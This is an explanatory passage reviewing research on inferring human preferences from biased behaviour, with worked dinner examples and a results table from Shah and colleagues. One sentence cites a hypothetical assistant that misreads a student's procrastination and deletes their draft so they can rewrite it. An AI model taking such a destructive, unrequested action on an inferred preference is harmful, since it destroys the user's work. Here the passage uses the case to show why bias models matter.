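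Evans and colleagues infer the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. In one test, the person ate doughnuts in two of three episodes and took a detour to the café in the other. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a model that assumed fixed preferences over time inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54%) chose the café. Such a slim majority is weak support for the model's answer, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than other people's guesses.

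Allowing more explanations also makes behavior ambiguous again. If a noodle shop on the detour is closed, the same path fits someone who wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The model favored false beliefs over temptation as the explanation, and so did a separate group of judges, who had no information about what the person knew.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer the reward together with the demonstrator's model of the environment. Their prior favours models that give high probability to the observed transitions, and a parameter λ sets the strength of this preference. They explain that without this prior, an observer can't tell a high reward from an optimistic belief about the chance of getting it.

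For example, suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth w more than a takeaway if it turns out well, and the same as a takeaway if it doesn't. If someone without cravings cooks on 80% of days, w times their believed chance of success is 1.386. If dinners turn out well 90% of the time and the person knows this, w is 1.54. If the person wrongly believes the chance is 50%, w is 2.77, but an observer with a large λ still infers 1.54.

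Wei and colleagues tested the prior on a 5-by-5 grid. With λ = 0.001, the demonstrator's inferred beliefs included illegal diagonal moves towards the goal, and some high rewards were far from the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, the high rewards were close to it. But this demonstrator knew the rules, so a prior favouring accurate beliefs was bound to help. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

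Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of a bias is often good enough. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports a similar result for demonstrators who are still learning, provided the observer knows they are learning. An observer who mistook a learner for someone with settled habits, or the reverse, barely raised the probability of the true reward above 4%, although the first mistake did less harm as the learner settled down. An observer who modelled the learning but misjudged one of its parameters usually did much better. When the true parameter was 0.5, any guess from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

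### Learning the bias from behaviour

An observer who models the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the delay to temptation might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

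Shah and colleagues tried to learn what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, instead of choosing a bias in advance. Since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward, they needed assumptions. Both their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some of those tasks, and the other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

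The method with known rewards first trains a neural network to reproduce the person's behaviour in the tasks where the observer knows the reward. It then freezes the network and adjusts the estimated rewards in the remaining tasks until the network's output matches the person's behaviour there. The method without known rewards trains the network on simulated optimal agents, uses it to estimate the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the estimates together.

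To illustrate the method with known rewards, suppose the observer knows that the person values a packed lunch at 1 more than a bought one, yet sees them bring one on only 22.5% of days. The log-odds are −1.24, so the impulse b is −2.24. Applying this b to the dinners gives a weight on cooking of 1.39, which is almost exactly right. But if the person has cravings only in the evening, they bring lunch on 73% of days, and the observer infers that b is 0 and wrongly applies this to dinner. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so it is a strong assumption that the bias is the same at lunch and dinner.

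They tested the methods on random 14-by-14 grids with 8,000 demonstrations. The 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the 12 had Boltzmann-rational noise. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible. The exact planner computes behaviour directly instead of using a network. A "naive" demonstrator gives in to temptations without foreseeing them.

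| Demonstrator | Exact planner | Network trained on optimal agents | Network trained on Boltzmann agents | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 96.1 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive with Boltzmann noise | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
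| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

With the same kind of network, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. The method without known rewards needed the assumption that people are close to optimal, and it earned only 2.6% when Shah and colleagues skipped the training on optimal agents.

They conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is small compared with the loss from using an imperfect network. Their evidence is the first row, where the exact planner earned about ten points more than the learned ones. The rest of the table supports a narrower conclusion. The exact planner also did better on naive demonstrators, even though it had the wrong model of them. But it failed badly on several kinds of noisy demonstrator, apparently because it allowed for very little randomness, and on average the learned planners beat it. They did not include an exact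 planner that assumes the right amount of noise, which might have beaten all the others.

The score is also a lenient test of the inferred values. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on these grids by finding the single best square and staying there, so a high score doesn't show that the other rewards were inferred correctly. All the demonstrators were simulated, and their biases stayed the same from grid to grid.

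### Asking for more demonstrations

The observer can also ask the person for help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup's distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to attend to it.

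Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own inverse temperature βᵢ, which makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ(τ)). The demonstrations determine only the products βᵢθᵢ. A product near zero could mean that the demonstrator is indifferent to the feature (θᵢ is near zero) or inattentive to it (βᵢ is near zero).

The robot decides what to ask about using the variance of each feature across demonstrations, which the averages in f̂ leave out. It simulates agents that do and don't care about a feature to learn how much variance to expect in each case. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features, with a prior from a language model that estimates which features people are likely to care about. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure of and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. The request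 should raise βᵢ without changing θᵢ, so a clear change in behaviour indicates that the person had been inattentive. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passively collected data.

The method handles lapses of attention better than systematic bias, because it treats consistent behaviour as a sign of care. If someone always carried the cup close to the laptop out of habit, the distance would vary little and the robot would have no reason to ask. The model also requires βᵢ ≥ 0, so it can't represent someone who reliably acts against their own values.

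### Comparisons, corrections and stated preferences

Suppose the observer asks the person each morning which dinner they would prefer, and the person says cooking 80% of the time. If these answers are unbiased, they imply θ = 1.386, and the dinners then imply b = −2.23. The observer can separate θ from b because the impulse affects only the dinners.

The observer's model has to include that difference. If the observer instead treats 2,000 answers and 2,000 dinners as equivalent choices, 55% of them favor cooking and the inferred weight is 0.20. With only 200 answers and the same 2,000 dinners, the share falls to 34.5% and the weight to −0.64, so the sign of the weight depends on how many questions the observer asked.

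Evidence that shares the bias doesn't help correct it. If the observer asks at dinner time, the answers also reflect θ + b. Corrections, such as stopping a kitchen robot from cooking to order pizza instead, reflect it too. Adding 2,000 such answers would leave the estimate at −0.847 and cut its standard deviation from 0.049 to 0.035.

Morning answers may also be biased. If people exaggerate their liking for cooking by an amount s, the answers give θ + s = 1.386 and the dinners give θ + b = −0.847. These two equations have three unknowns, so they do not determine θ. One solution is that the person has no impulse (b = 0), really prefers takeaways (θ = −0.847) and exaggerates by s = 2.23. An observer who assumes that s is between −0.5 and 0.5 can conclude that θ is between 0.89 and 1.89.

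A limit of this kind can also be added to a feasible reward set. Kim and colleagues note that information about how much better one behaviour is than another adds linear constraints to the set. Let Δ now be the reward for cooking minus the reward for a takeaway. If we allow the person to lose up to 0.7 in reward, the 30% share is consistent with every value of Δ from −1 to 1. If we are also told that cooking is better by at least 0.2, only values from 0.2 to 1 remain, so this narrower range depends entirely on trusting that statement.

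Experiments show that combining types of feedback can improve learning when errors in the feedback are random. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) treats every piece of feedback as a partial ranking of trajectories. A good demonstration, for example, ranks above whatever the learning agent currently does. In four simulated tasks, this method outperformed two existing ways of combining demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in another, and a mixture that included examples of bad behaviour in the fourth.

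Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compare six types of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of which situations are good. They point out that a mixture might correct the biases of the individual types or add new ones specific to each type. They generated all the feedback from the true reward and added only random noise, so they can't tell from their experiments which happens. Brown and colleagues also simulated their feedback from the true reward.

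Evidence from people is less encouraging. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) reports that answers to carefully designed questions can predict actual choices, but that concerns about systematic bias remain. Some earlier methods for combining answers with choices limit how far the preferences behind the answers can differ from those behind the choices, much like the limit on s.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines experiments on safe and risky options, including 424 in which the same people chose between options and stated how much an option was worth to them. The paper's model allows for noise in both the choices and the valuations, but given each person's stated valuation, the choices still often looked inconsistent with stable preferences.
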